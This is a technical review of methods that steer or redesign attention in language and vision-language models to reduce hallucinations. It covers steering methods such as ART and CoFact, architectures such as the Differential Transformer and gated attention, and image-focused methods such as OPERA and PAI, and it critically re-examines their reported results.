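Luo and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, logic, general knowledge and school mathematics. In one example, Raymond was born 6 years before Samantha, who is now 31. To find Raymond's age, the unmodified model subtracted the 6 years, but with ART it correctly added them.

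Average accuracy rose in every model, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most individual gains are weak evidence on their own, although the consistency across models is some evidence of a real effect. The gain was smallest in the largest model. Llama-2-7B lost about one point on each of two general-knowledge sets. None of these tasks measures whether a model reports a long document faithfully.

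The opposite replacement had a much larger effect. When Luo and colleagues gave local heads uniform attention, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 7.5% on mathematics and from 51.2% to 0% on the multiple-choice questions about misconceptions. Guessing would score above 0%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 88.1% to 64.5% on mathematics. Coherent output depends on some early heads attending sharply, although making a few more heads do so adds little.

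ART chooses heads by their attention patterns, without any task data, but the researchers settled on 10% because it worked best on small samples from the same datasets. Beam search, an old decoding method that follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, did about as well as ART without changing attention. On Llama-3-8B, beam search scored 46.0% on misconceptions, 41.0% on logic and 84.3% on mathematics, while ART scored 45.8%, 41.4% and 84.0%. Combining the two did slightly better than either alone.

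### Giving some heads more influence

*CoFact* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many heads in a layer attend to the same tokens. It changes how much each head contributes to the layer's output, and scores the heads at every step:

utility = α × contribution − β × redundancy

A head's contribution is how much the layer's output changes when the head is removed, and its redundancy is how similar its attention pattern is to those of the other heads in the layer. The constants α and β set the balance between the two, and a softmax turns the heads' utilities into multipliers for their outputs. Focus here means variety among heads, whether or not they attend to the supplied context.

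On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose in all six models, by 3.8 to 18.4 points. The largest gain was in Llama-2-7B, from 49.4% to 67.8%. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, Llama-3-8B gained only 1.3 and 2.1 points. The method therefore seems to work better on TruthfulQA than on ordinary factual questions. TruthfulQA counts an evasive answer as truthful, so it also scores whether answers are informative.

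In one of the paper's own comparisons, giving all heads in Llama-2-7B equal multipliers raised the share of truthful answers to 64.4%, nearly as high as with CoFact, but lowered the share of informative answers from 90.2% to 67.3%. Choosing particular heads therefore explains little of the gain in truthfulness, though CoFact did keep the answers informative (93.7%).

The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness is less reliable. For the unmodified Llama-2-7B, the combined score is the product of the two rates (49.39% × 90.22% = 44.56%). The same calculation for CoFact gives 63.5%, but the paper reports 59.9%, so the two combined scores may not be comparable. The questions came without documents, so CoFact's results concern factual hallucinations and don't show whether the method makes a model more faithful to its input.

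### Harm to other abilities

Luo and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that edit selected heads. ACT reduces the weight on attention sinks in the middle and later parts of the input, and ITI shifts the outputs of heads associated with truthful answers. On Llama-3-8B, both left accuracy on TruthfulQA within a point of the original 45.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83.1% to 72.8% with ACT and to 66.7% with ITI. Researchers may not tune other people's methods as carefully as their own, but a loss of 10 to 16 points is large, and testing only truthfulness would not have revealed it.

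Other harm appears only when the context is unhelpful. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) compared several methods that steer a model's internal activations towards the supplied context. Every method made the models more accurate when the context contained updated facts that contradicted their stored knowledge. Most methods also did little harm on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, or on questions without context. But a distracting passage significantly reduced accuracy with every method.

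These methods mostly don't edit attention weights, but attention steering carries a similar risk because a uniform bias raises the weight on misleading passages as well as relevant ones. The COMPASS evaluation doesn't report separate results for irrelevant context, so it leaves the second half of premise 5 largely untested.

Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which providers of commercial chatbots rarely give. The largest model in the PASTA, COMPASS, ART and CoFact experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the models date from 2021 to 2024. Newer models may follow marked instructions and use supplied facts more reliably, which would leave less for steering to correct.

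### Changing the output instead

If the aim is for the document to have more influence on the answer, researchers can increase that influence directly. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), runs the model with and without the context at each step and compares the next-token probabilities:

new probability ∝ (probability with context)^(1+α) / (probability without context)^α

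The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. A larger α gives the context more influence. Suppose a report gives 1947 as the opening year of a bridge, but the model learned 1932 in training. With the report in its context, the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.6 and "1947" 0.4. Without the report, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If α is 1, the formula gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 for "1932" and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6 for "1947". After rescaling, "1947" has a probability of 0.8.

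This method requires running the model twice for every token, but it doesn't require a list of attention heads or a theory of what they do. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) describes it as an effective way to reduce hallucinations that come from the model's stored knowledge.

The method also amplifies misreadings. Suppose the report correctly gives 1932 but also mentions repairs in 2011, and this mention raises the probability of "2011" from 0.01 to 0.30 while "1932" falls from 0.99 to 0.70. The unmodified model would still most likely answer correctly, but with α at 1, the method raises the probability of "2011" to about 0.95.

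*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) similarly avoids retraining by raising the scores of candidate tokens that appear in the context. Some versions use attention weights to decide the size of the increase. The method consistently improved faithfulness in tests of summarisation and question answering, but a method like this could also favour a wrong word that appears in the document.

### Changing the input or asking again

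*System 2 Attention*, which Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, has the model rewrite the prompt without its irrelevant parts and then answer from the new version. A removed token gets no weight in any head or layer, which biasing selected heads cannot achieve. The method also does not require knowing which heads matter. However, the model has to identify what is relevant before it answers. If it drops a necessary sentence or changes a figure while rewriting, the final answer can follow the new prompt exactly and still be wrong.

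Zhang, Yin and colleagues' passage selection and Du and colleagues' recitation method shorten the input in a similar way, and both improved some results.

Another option is to ask the same question several times. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) consider tasks with one fixed input and one clearly correct answer. If each run is independent and correct with probability p, the chance that all N runs are wrong is

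(1 − p)^N

The test used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which had to return the word at a given position in a short sentence, such as the seventh. On the hardest of three tasks, it was right 33% of the time. At that rate, ten runs would all be wrong only about 1.8% of the time.

The method still needs a way to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Rautenberg and Schippkus use judges, which would normally be further calls to a language model. In the experiment, they simulated judges that were wrong at random 25% of the time. On the hardest task, about 40% of the answers that one such judge accepts would still be wrong. The formula predicts that this falls below 1% if an accepted answer must also win a majority of 17 further votes. The simulations matched the predictions closely.

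This agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulated judges were designed to make independent mistakes. Real judges based on one model may all accept the same plausible error, and then more votes don't help. Repetition also works poorly if the model nearly always makes the same mistake. If strong stored knowledge leaves it with only a 0.1% chance of giving the document's answer, about 3,000 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

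## Architectures trained for sharper attention

Steering changes the attention of a trained model, whose later layers have learned to work with the original attention weights. If a model is trained with a different attention formula from the start, its other parts can adapt to that formula, and no one has to choose which heads to edit or when.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) starts from the observation that ordinary transformers give little weight to an answer buried among many documents. It calls the weight on irrelevant context *attention noise* and tries to cancel it by subtraction:

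DiffAttn = (softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d))V

Each head has two sets of queries and keys, so it computes two sets of attention weights, or maps. It subtracts λ times the second map from the first and uses the result to mix the value vectors. The model learns one λ per layer, initialized at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the last.

Suppose a head in such a model has to find the year in the earlier bridge report, and λ is 0.6. The weights below are invented.

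| Token | First map | Second map | First − 0.6 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| "2011" | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| All other tokens | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

"1932" keeps most of its weight, while the weight on "2011" becomes negative. The head then subtracts a little of the value vector for "2011", so if the head copies years, the model becomes less likely to output "2011". Softmax alone can't do this because its weights are always positive.

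The weights now sum to 1 − λ instead of 1, so the design normalises each head's result to keep outputs at a similar scale. Without this step, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 3.062 to 3.122, worse than the 3.087 of an ordinary transformer.

The formula alone does not separate noise from relevant attention. If the second map had put 0.40 on "1932" and 0.10 on "2011", the subtraction would have left 0.16 and 0.14, and the right year would have lost most of its lead. During training, the model has to learn to make the two maps agree on irrelevant tokens and differ on relevant ones.

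### Finding one fact among several

The main retrieval test hid sentences in texts of about 4,000 tokens. Each sentence assigned a "magic number" to a city, and the model had to give the numbers for one or two of the cities. Both models had about 3 billion parameters and the same training data. Each figure is an average of results with the answer at five different positions, with 50 samples per position.

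| Hidden facts | Cities in the question | Transformer | Differential Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The ordinary transformer reliably found a single fact in a text of this length. Its accuracy fell when the text also contained other sentences of the same form, and subtraction helped most in these cases. With eight hidden facts and up to 64,000 tokens, the Differential Transformer's accuracy stayed fairly stable while the ordinary model's declined.

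The Differential Transformer also put more of its attention on the answer and less on noise. *Shared DIFF Transformer* (Cang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the original figures next to its own. Depending on the answer's position, the ordinary transformer put 3% to 9% of its attention on the answer and about half on noise, while the Differential Transformer put 27% to 40% on the answer and 1% or 2% on noise.

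This looks like a large increase in the share of attention going to relevant text, but the figures are hard to interpret. In the Differential Transformer, 59% to 72% of the attention is counted as neither relevant nor noise, and may go to the question or the first token. *Differential Transformer* calls the scores normalised without explaining how it treats negative weights. If positive and negative weights cancel in the noise total, the total could be near zero even though the head makes heavy use of the noise tokens.

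Cang and colleagues also tested a variant whose two attention maps share most of their parameters. It raised the share of attention on the answer further, to between 33% and 44%, but accuracy with six hidden facts rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. They did not test hallucination.

### The hallucination results

The original paper tested it with the same two 3-billion-parameter models. Following Chuang and colleagues' protocol, GPT-4o judged whether each output was accurate and free of hallucinations by comparing it with a reference answer. The inputs contained the correct facts, so the errors were mostly contextual hallucinations. The standard errors in the last column are based on the sample size of 100 per dataset and assume that the samples are independent.

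| Dataset | Transformer | Differential Transformer | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 9 | 7.0 |
| CNN/DM (summaries) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 9 | 6.8 |
| MultiNews (summaries) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Qasper (questions) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 11 | 6.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.36 | 0.46 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 2WikiMQA (questions) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 7 | 6.6 |

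Only the gain on MultiNews exceeds two standard errors by itself. The average gain over all six datasets is 10.8 points, nearly four times its standard error of about 2.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall improvement. If both models answered the same 100 items, as seems likely, the uncertainty is probably even smaller.

The Differential Transformer still failed on 39% to 64% of the items. GPT-4o also judged hallucination and other inaccuracies together. A small model fails this test whether it misunderstands a question about a research paper or ignores the relevant paragraph, so a more capable model would score higher even if it attended to its input no better.

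### Better focus or a better model

The Differential Transformer is more capable overall than an ordinary transformer of the same size. According to the paper's fitted curves, a version with 6.8 billion parameters predicts text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 11 billion, and a version with 7.8 billion matches one with 13.1 billion. The hallucination test compared models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, so in predictive ability it resembled a comparison between an ordinary transformer and one about 1.6 times its size. The larger one would probably make fewer mistakes anyway.

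Researchers would need to compare models with equal loss to separate the two explanations. A simple way would be to compare the Differential Transformer after 160 billion training tokens with the ordinary model after 251 billion, since the same curves show that they predict text about equally well at those points. The researchers measured both models' loss every 40 billion tokens, so they could have run the hallucination test on intermediate versions if they had kept them. The paper reports no such comparison and says only that the improvement "possibly stems" from better focus.

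In the same paper, average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks rose from 55.4% to 56.2% without worked examples and from 56.4% to 58.0% with five. These gains are much smaller than those on retrieval and hallucination, which is some indirect evidence that the design particularly helps a model use its input. But a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, and a small improvement in a model can change its retrieval accuracy abruptly.

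A breakdown of the loss is less favourable to this view. For the models with 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers separated tokens that complete a phrase already seen in the context from all other tokens. If the benefit came mainly from better use of the input, the loss should have fallen more on the repeated phrases. It fell by 0.018 on those tokens (from 0.898 to 0.880) and by 0.025 on the others (from 3.272 to 3.247). In proportion to the starting loss, however, the repeated phrases improved more (2.0% compared with 0.8%). These results are therefore consistent with a mixture of better focus and greater general ability.

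### Other explanations for the gains

Researchers also disagree about whether the subtraction cancels noise. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own version because the original model was not public. The two attention maps were more alike on ordinary tokens than on the 5% with the most weight, so the subtraction removed something they had in common. But except in the bottom layers, attention was less concentrated than in an ordinary transformer, with fewer weights close to zero and higher entropy.

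Attention can become less concentrated and still put more weight on the answer. Suppose an ordinary head puts 0.80 of its weight on an attention sink, 0.05 on the answer and 0.01 on each of 15 other tokens. Its entropy is about 1.5 bits. A head that puts 0.40 on the answer and spreads the rest evenly over 16 other tokens has an entropy of about 3.4 bits, but it puts eight times as much weight on the answer. This could reconcile Kong and colleagues' measurements with the original ones, although the two sets come from different models.

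Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to three other changes. Negative weights let a head treat a token as evidence against something instead of ignoring it. The heads duplicate each other less. Training also goes more smoothly, although much of that benefit disappears if λ is fixed during training.

They then built a method called DEX, which adds some of these properties to a trained model without changing its attention formula. DEX subtracts a learned transformation of a head's output from that output:

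O′ = O − λ f(O)

After brief further training, the average score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 60.2 to 64.2 on 11 benchmarks. Other training methods on the same data reached at most 61.9. About nine tenths of the gain came from two benchmarks, and on one of them, a test of what pronouns refer to, the unmodified model had scored below chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that most of the Differential Transformer's benefit doesn't require sharper attention.

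Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026), in *NDT*, challenge the noise explanation by *adding* the maps instead of subtracting them. They suggest that the maps specialise in different aspects of a text, such as emotional words and negations, and that the benefit comes from combining them. If so, subtraction isn't essential. They trained small models to classify text by sentiment. The table gives accuracy in percent. Both modified designs used exactly two maps, and the design that added them gave the second map a positive weight.

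| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Maps subtracted | Maps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 83.99 | 84.20 | 85.56 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 90.85 | 91.53 | 91.74 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.73 | 60.50 | 60.36 |
| Financial tweets | 81.99 | 82.33 | 80.90 |
| Average | 79.39 | 79.64 | 79.64 |

Adding and subtracting did equally well on average. The paper's main result, an advantage of up to 1.36 points over subtraction, comes from comparing the Differential Transformer with whichever of 12 additive or mixed designs had the highest test accuracy on each dataset. Subtraction improved on ordinary attention by only a quarter of a point, so these tasks show little improvement for either theory to explain. Sentiment classification also doesn't require a model to pick one fact out of several similar ones, the task on which the original design had its largest advantage.

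### The second version

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subtraction but changes three things. Each head now calculates its own λ at every token, and a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. The two maps use different queries but share keys and values. The model no longer normalises each head's output.

Ye and colleagues found that the normalisation in the original design caused very large gradients and made large training runs unstable. When a head spreads its weight evenly over 8,192 tokens with unrelated value vectors, the vectors mostly cancel, and the result is about 1/90 of their usual size. The normalisation scaled this result back up by a factor of about 90, which enlarged the gradients and meant that a head with nothing useful to copy still added a vector of normal size. In the new version, a head adds almost nothing if its two maps are nearly identical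 and λ is close to 1.

When Ye and colleagues subtracted attention maps that did not share keys and values, training became clearly unstable and the loss was higher. The original design processed 5% to 12% fewer tokens per second than an ordinary transformer in the 2024 tests, and it could be slower when generating text because it had to load the stored values twice. Ye and colleagues say that the new version generates text as fast as an ordinary transformer. Its extra queries need more parameters, which they take from elsewhere in the network.

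The new version of attention was tested in several large models, including one with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. After a trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with ordinary attention, which corresponds to a perplexity 2% to 3% lower. The loss also had fewer sudden jumps. An ordinary transformer with extra heads to match the number of parameters did worse than the new version, so the gain doesn't come from parameters alone.

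In January 2026, Ye and colleagues were still running the experiments and had not tested the models on long inputs or reported hallucination rates. They promised a more formal report once the experiments were complete, but had apparently not published one by early October.

### Letting a head switch itself off

Other designs leave the weights positive and instead relax the rule that they must sum to one, which is part of the reason why attention sinks form. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two openly available models in which every head has an additional learned number in the denominator of the softmax. With z for the attention scores and s for the learned number, the weight on token j is

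e^(zⱼ) / (e^s + the sum of e^(z) over all tokens)

In the "Ana lives in Lima" example, the terms for the four words summed to 24.80, and "Lima" had a weight of 0.81. If s is 3, the denominator grows by 20.09, the weight on "Lima" drops to 0.45, and all four weights sum to 0.55. If no word is relevant and all four scores are 0, the weights sum to only 0.17. The head then has much less effect on the residual stream, without a sink.

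The additional term doesn't direct attention to relevant words, since the weight on "Lima" is 7.4 times the weight on "Ana" with or without it. The term also loses its effect as the text grows, unless the head gives irrelevant tokens low scores. With 10,000 tokens that all score 0, the weights would again sum to more than 0.99.

The extra term is probably more useful in gpt-oss than in many other models. Half of gpt-oss's layers can attend only to the last 128 tokens, so they cannot attend to the first token of a long text. Llama-2 broke down in a similar situation, when Xiao and colleagues removed its first tokens, but gpt-oss was trained with the extra term as a substitute.

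The model card includes hallucination rates on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and PersonQA. These rates depend on the models' entire design and training, not just the sink term. To measure the sink term's effect, OpenAI would have had to train an otherwise identical model without it.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, made that kind of comparison for a different off switch. They multiply each head's output by a *gate*, a value between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token's vector:

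gated output = output × σ(xW)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, x is the token's vector and W is a learned matrix. The softmax stays the same, but a gate near 0 stops the head from adding much. Of the more than 30 variants the researchers compared, the best used a separate gate for every entry of a head's output, though a single gate per head worked almost as well.

| Model with 15 billion parameters | Perplexity | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8k) |
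|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6.026 | 58.79% | 52.92% |
| Ordinary attention with more heads | 5.953 | 58.45% | 53.30% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.05% | 54.44% |
| One gate per entry | 5.761 | 60.82% | 55.27% |

The second and fourth models have the same number of additional parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. Gains were smaller in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and much more training, where general knowledge rose from 59.10% to 59.61% and mathematics from 69.07% to 70.20%.

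Gating also nearly eliminated the attention sink. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. If the sink was taking weight the model needed for relevant words, performance on long inputs should have improved considerably. Qiu and colleagues report a gain of over 10 points on RULER. But a summary on a personal blog, also titled *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), says the gated models were only slightly better at 32,000 tokens, the length they were trained for. The large advantage appeared at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, after the researchers extended the models' context.

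This pattern supports the view that sinks mostly hold attention weight a head doesn't need. Moving more than 40% of all attention away from the first token made little difference at familiar lengths. Ordinary models may do worse at unfamiliar lengths because the balance between the sink and the other tokens is lost, which is roughly the blog's explanation.

Other comparisons suggest that gating has a real but sometimes small general benefit. In *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026), the better of two gated designs lowered perplexity from 6.790 to 6.759 at the largest training budget. Both designs raised accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test, by less than one point, and each result averages only two training runs. *GatedV* (2026) tested a newer variant in models with 2 and 26 million parameters, where it lowered perplexity by 2.0% and 2.4%. Alibaba's Qwen team considered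 the gate useful enough to include in its Qwen3-Next models, according to the NeurIPS 2025 version of Qiu and colleagues' paper.

### Longer texts and fewer competitors

None of these off switches directly prevents dilution. By the earlier formula, a relevant token keeps its weight in a longer text if its lead in score grows with ln n, where n is the number of tokens. *Length-scaled softmax* makes the lead grow this way automatically by multiplying all scores by a factor proportional to ln n before the softmax.

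Suppose the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, where a relevant token with a lead of 7 has a weight of 0.52. At 100,000 tokens, the weight would be only 0.01 without scaling. The factor at that length is ln 100,000 / ln 1,000, or 1.67, which raises the lead to 11.7 and the weight to 0.54. For a token with a lead of 5, scaling only partly offsets the added length, and the weight still falls from 0.13 to 0.04. Like the lower temperature in Veličković and colleagues' experiment, scaling also increases the lead of a wrong token, so it helps only if the head already gives the right token the highest score.

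*Trained sparse attention* reduces the number of competing tokens instead. Many designs divide the text into blocks, give each block a rough score, and compute ordinary attention only over the highest-scoring ones. All other tokens get a weight of exactly zero. If the model keeps 2,000 out of 100,000 tokens, including the relevant one, a lead of 5 gives that token a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.0015. If the model discards the relevant block, no head that uses this selection can attend to the answer. Their main purpose is to save computation by not comparing every token with every other one.

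Improvements in sparse designs can have causes other than sparsity. Qiu and colleagues point out that Native Sparse Attention, a well-known example, also includes gates, and that its published results don't separate the effect of the gates from that of sparsity. Finding one hidden sentence is also a limited test of sparse attention. *Prefilling-dLLM v2* (2026) adds a trained block selector to a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one set of results, the model scored 99% or 100% on one kind of hidden-sentence test but between 8% and 42% on two others. It was also given the length of the correct answer in advance, which ordinary users could not provide.

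### What the comparisons measured

Of the designs with a direct comparison against ordinary attention, only the original Differential Transformer has published hallucination results of this kind.

| Design | Tested against ordinary attention | Hallucination results |
|---|---|---|
| Differential Transformer | Loss, benchmarks, retrieval, hallucination | Six datasets, 100 samples each |
| Shared DIFF Transformer | Loss, benchmarks, retrieval | None |
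| Differential Transformer V2 | Loss, training stability | None as of January 2026 |
| Sink term in gpt-oss | No separate test | Complete models only |
| Gated attention | Perplexity, benchmarks, training stability, long inputs | None among the main results |

Training stability is a different problem from incoherence. At a high learning rate, one of Qiu and colleagues' ordinary models failed to train, while the gated version trained normally. Stability makes a design cheaper and less risky to train, but the finished model can still loop or contradict itself.

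These designs might prevent one kind of incoherence, in which a model repeating a word starts writing unrelated text after hundreds of repetitions. Yona and colleagues traced this failure to the neurons that create attention sinks. If a gated model doesn't develop those neurons, it should be able to repeat a word for much longer. Testing this would require only a trained gated model, a matched ungated one and a list of words to repeat.

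## Attention to the image in vision-language models

Whether a summary is faithful to a document is often a matter of judgement, and many of the studies discussed so far left that judgement to GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Photographs allow a simpler test, because an object the model mentions, such as a dog, is either in the picture or not. Researchers have therefore tried many of the same ideas on vision-language models, which write text about images.

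### How an image joins the text

A vision-language model adds a vision encoder and a projector to an ordinary language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, often one for each small square of the picture, and the projector converts them into vectors that the language model can process. These image tokens go into the same sequence as the text, usually near the beginning. An attention head then divides its weight among the image, the user's request and the model's own output.

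In *OPERA* (2023), Huang, Dong and colleagues tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. LLaVA-1.5, which most later studies use, represents an image as 576 tokens, while MiniGPT-4 condenses it into 32.

### Counting invented objects

Huang and colleagues used two measures that most later researchers also used. One, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the right answer "yes". The rest are about absent objects, which are either chosen at random, common in the whole collection of images, or often found with something in the picture. Questions of the last kind, called adversarial, are the hardest.

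CHAIR checks free descriptions, usually of 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. It has two versions:

object rate (CHAIR_I) = invented objects / all objects mentioned

caption rate (CHAIR_S) = captions with an invented object / all captions

If one caption correctly names five objects, and another correctly names a dog and a ball but adds a bench that isn't there, CHAIR's object rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, and its caption rate is 50%. Neither rate penalises omissions, so a model that named only the most obvious object in each picture could score close to zero on both. CHAIR also does not count errors in colour, position or number.

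### Text that outweighs the image

A common explanation for invented objects is that text gradually outweighs the image. As the output grows, attention is spread over more tokens, and this alone can reduce the image's share, just as it can for a text passage. The text already written also affects what comes next, so a caption that has mentioned a road is likely to add cars even if the road is empty.

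Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, tested how often the text alone produces such errors. When a model had invented an object, they removed the image, kept the caption up to that point and let the model continue. In a substantial share of cases, the model named the same object again, which they call *text inertia*. This shows that the text was enough to cause the error in those cases, but not that the model had ignored the image when it was there.

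Huang and colleagues noticed a more specific pattern. Invented objects often appeared within ten tokens of a full stop or similar token that received high weight from all the tokens after it. They suspect that such *summary tokens* collect information from the preceding text, and that the model then relies on them instead of the image. Their method, OPERA, discourages this pattern during beam search with five candidate captions:

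1. For each candidate, OPERA takes the attention weights among recently generated tokens and multiplies them by 50.
2. For each of these tokens, it multiplies together the scaled weights that later tokens put on it. If three later tokens each give a full stop a weight of 0.1, the product is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. With weights of 0.01, it is only 0.125.
3. It subtracts the largest product from the candidate's score, which makes other candidates more likely to win.
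4. If the same summary token keeps producing the largest product, the model returns to that token and chooses a different continuation.

Replacing ordinary beam search with OPERA lowered the caption rate from 50.4% to 36.2% in Shikra, another of the four models, but only from 48.8% to 44.6% in LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, F1 rose by less than a point in three models and by three points in MiniGPT-4. Huang and colleagues expected a small effect on POPE because a one-sentence answer leaves little room for summary tokens to form.

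OPERA's penalty doesn't depend on the attention weights on image tokens, so a candidate can avoid it even if the model attends no more to the image. The results are evidence that summary tokens play a role in hallucination, but only indirect evidence that too little attention to the image does.

### Raising the weight on the image

Liu and colleagues' own method, PAI, does raise attention to the image. Before softmax, it changes the attention score of every image token to

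new score = score + α × |score|

With α at 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3. PAI makes this change in all heads, but skips the early layers. It then runs the model again without the image and subtracts a tenth of the resulting probabilities from 1.1 times the original ones. Context-aware decoding does much the same for documents.

Liu and colleagues intend the formula to strengthen attention in the direction the model already favours. It does this for positive scores, but when a head's scores are negative, it gives the largest increase to the parts of the picture that match the head's query worst. For example, a score of −2 rises by 1 to −1, while a score of −6 rises by 3 to −3.

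With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, PAI lowered LLaVA's caption rate from 46.6% to 24.8%. This effect is much larger than OPERA's, but it depends heavily on α. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for LLaVA in percent. The last column shows recall (the share of real objects that the captions mention), estimated from F1 by taking precision as 100 minus the object rate.

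| α | Caption rate | Object rate | F1 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 | 68 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 | 47 |

At 0.6, the model invented very little but left out about half of the real objects. At 0.7, the responses became so unbalanced that Liu and colleagues stopped the experiment. The chosen setting of 0.5 nearly halved the caption rate and lowered recall by about six points. In another table in the paper, which gives an F1 of 75.7 for the same setting, the drop in recall is about four points.

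Some of that improvement could come from less detailed captions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, limiting unmodified LLaVA-1.5 to 64 tokens instead of 512 lowered the caption rate from 45.0% to 20.6% and the object rate from 14.7% to 6.2%. A fair test of PAI would shorten the unmodified model's captions until they mentioned the same share of real objects as PAI's, then compare the errors. However, GPT-4V, which saw the images, rated PAI's captions for LLaVA as slightly more detailed than the originals (5.36 against 5.24 out of 10), though it rated captions for only 50 images.

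### Heads that favour text

PAI changes every head in the layers it covers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the components responsible for hallucination by ablating them one at a time and measuring how much the probability of invented objects fell. In LLaVA-7B, removing an attention layer had about 3.5 times the effect of removing a feed-forward layer.

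They then scored each head by its effect on invented objects minus its effect on real ones, since some heads support every object word. The 20 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,024, were mostly in the middle and later layers and gave text 4.75 times as much weight as the image. Their attention to text also resembled that of the language model LLaVA was built on, and the strongest of them changed little during training on images. High attention to text was not enough to make a head harmful, since one head in the last layers had the same bias but no role in inventing objects.

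When Yang and colleagues reduced these heads' weights on text, the model invented fewer objects. Increasing their weights on the image had no such effect. However, the researchers reduced the text weights as far as zero but multiplied the image weights by at most 3.5. If a head gives text 4.75 times as much weight as the image, text still gets more weight after that increase. The result also suggests that the invented objects may come from what these heads copy from earlier text rather than from a lack of visual information.

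Switching off text attention in these heads at every step made the captions worse, so the method does this only when a head puts more than 40% of its weight on text. This lowered the caption rate in LLaVA-7B from 51.8% to 29.6%. The choice of heads matters, because choosing them without subtracting their effect on real objects lowered the rate only to 41.8%. Three people also rated 500 responses per method from 1 to 5. The average score for avoiding hallucination rose from 3.25 to 3.87, while the score for fluency and detail fell slightly, from 3.99 to 3.85.

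### Running out of things to describe

Objects mentioned later in a caption are wrong more often, as expected if text outweighs the image as the caption grows. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) investigated whether length itself causes these errors. They measured each invented object's position as a fraction of the response, and then changed the context in two ways.

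One test put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model for other details. Invented objects then appeared earlier in the response, and earlier still when the prompt included more sentences. This fits the idea that accumulated text causes the errors. The other test added no text but cropped each image to about a third of its area, and the errors again came earlier. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for any image, so cropping didn't change the number of image tokens, and dilution can't explain this result.

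Zheng and colleagues propose that a model tries to give a complete description without repeating itself. Once it has named everything it can recognise, it adds objects that would plausibly be there. This happens sooner if the image is cropped or the prompt already covers the main objects. The model's attention to the image also tends to be scattered when it names an invented object, as one would expect if there is nothing to find. On this account, the scattered attention results partly from the model continuing to write, and putting more weight on the image would not give it another real object to name.

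### Steering only some of the steps

Raising attention to the whole image at every step can also amplify irrelevant parts of it. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinate when they attend too much to either the text or the image, so a uniform increase could worsen hallucinations caused by too much attention to the image. In *See Only When Needed*, Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore try to limit both where and when they steer the model.

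CAI compares the current token's vector with each image token at the bottom of the model. It uses this similarity in place of PAI's fixed α, so image patches that match the current token get a larger increase in attention. It applies this change only in the last few layers, and only if the prediction read from the previous layer is uncertain. In one test on LLaVA, this affected between 7% and 39% of tokens, depending on the layer.

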